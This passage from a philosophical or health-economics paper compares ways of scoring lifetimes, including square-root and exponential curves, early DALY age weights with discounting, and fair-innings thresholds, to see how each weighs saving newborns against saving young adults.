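Parfit's and Adler's arguments are about equal benefits, but a baby's only year may be a smaller benefit than a year of adult life, with its friendships, work and memories. If so, the mistake is using years to measure welfare at the start of life, not giving priority to the worse off. Correcting the measure helps less than we might expect, however. Suppose the first year is worth only a tenth as much as any later one. Under the square root, 29 one-year lives would still outweigh the life of 80 years. The power form is therefore also partly at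 fault, because its curve is so steep near zero that even a tiny benefit counts for a lot.

### Age weights, thresholds and gentler curves

The next table compares several ways of scoring a life of t years. The last column gives the value of saving a newborn relative to saving a 20-year-old when both would live to 80.

| Score of a life | One-year lives that outweigh 80 years | One-day lives that do so | Newborn relative to 20-year-old |
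|---|---|---|---|
| t | 81 | 29,201 | 1.33 |
| t^0.8 | 34 | About 3,700 | 1.49 |
| √t | 9 | 171 | 2 |
| √(t + 10) − √10 | 41 | About 14,600 | 1.58 |
| 1 − e^(−0.02t) | 41 | About 14,600 | 1.70 |
| Early DALY age weights, added up | About 1,060 | About 140 million | 1.30 |
| 1 if t is at least 70, otherwise 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough | 1 |

None of these scores falls as life gets longer, so no ratio in the last column is below 1, and none of the scores can give priority to the young adult.

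The designers of disability-adjusted life years tried to give more weight to the middle of life because they considered the well-being of some age groups "instrumental in making society flourish". In the version they introduced in the early 1990s, a year lived at age x had a weight of 0.1658xe^(−0.04x), which is zero at birth, rises to about 1.5 at age 25 and falls below 1 at around 55. They also discounted future years at 3%. A young adult's death counted as worse than a newborn's only when age weights and discounting were combined. With both, someone who would otherwise have lived to 80 lost 33 weighted years by dying at birth, 37 at age 10 and 35 at age 20.

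Persad and colleagues objected that the argument about a flourishing society would equally justify extra weight for anyone who earns a lot or cares for others. They think a year is worth as much to an old person as to a young one, and that the young should have priority because they have had fewer years. The Global Burden of Disease study, which produces the best-known DALY figures, dropped both the age weights and the discounting in its 2010 edition for a simpler measure in which a healthy year counts the same at any age. This removed the judgement about usefulness, but it again made birth the worst time to die. McMahan calls it "a terrible mistake" to save premature infants ahead of a greater number of 10-year-olds.

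A threshold avoids the problem of one-year lives completely if the planner counts only how many people reach it. But Davies reports an objection by Iwao Hirose and Greg Bognar that, if a complete life lasts 70 years, this planner would rather give one more year to a 69-year-old than 49 more years to a 20-year-old, who would still die a year short. Davies doubts that supporters of the complete lives system would accept this. Under the softer fair-innings rule, which counts each year after 70 as half a year, it takes 76 one-year lives to outweigh one 80-year life, but children get no priority over middle-aged adults.

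The remaining option is a concave function whose slope at zero is finite, such as the Kolm–Pollak exponential in the table. A planner who wants to stay close to the square root can add ten years to every lifetime before taking the root, then subtract √10 so that a lifetime of zero still scores 0. Extra time for someone who would die at 10 then counts 1.9 times as much as for someone who would die at 60, compared with 2.4 times under the plain square root, so children keep much of their priority. Extra time for a newborn counts 2.6 times as much as at 60, whereas under the plain square root the ratio has no limit. This function violates scale independence, and the planner has to explain why the added number is ten rather than five or twenty. But there is little separate reason to require scale independence for lifetimes, and giving it up seems better than preferring nine years of life to eighty.
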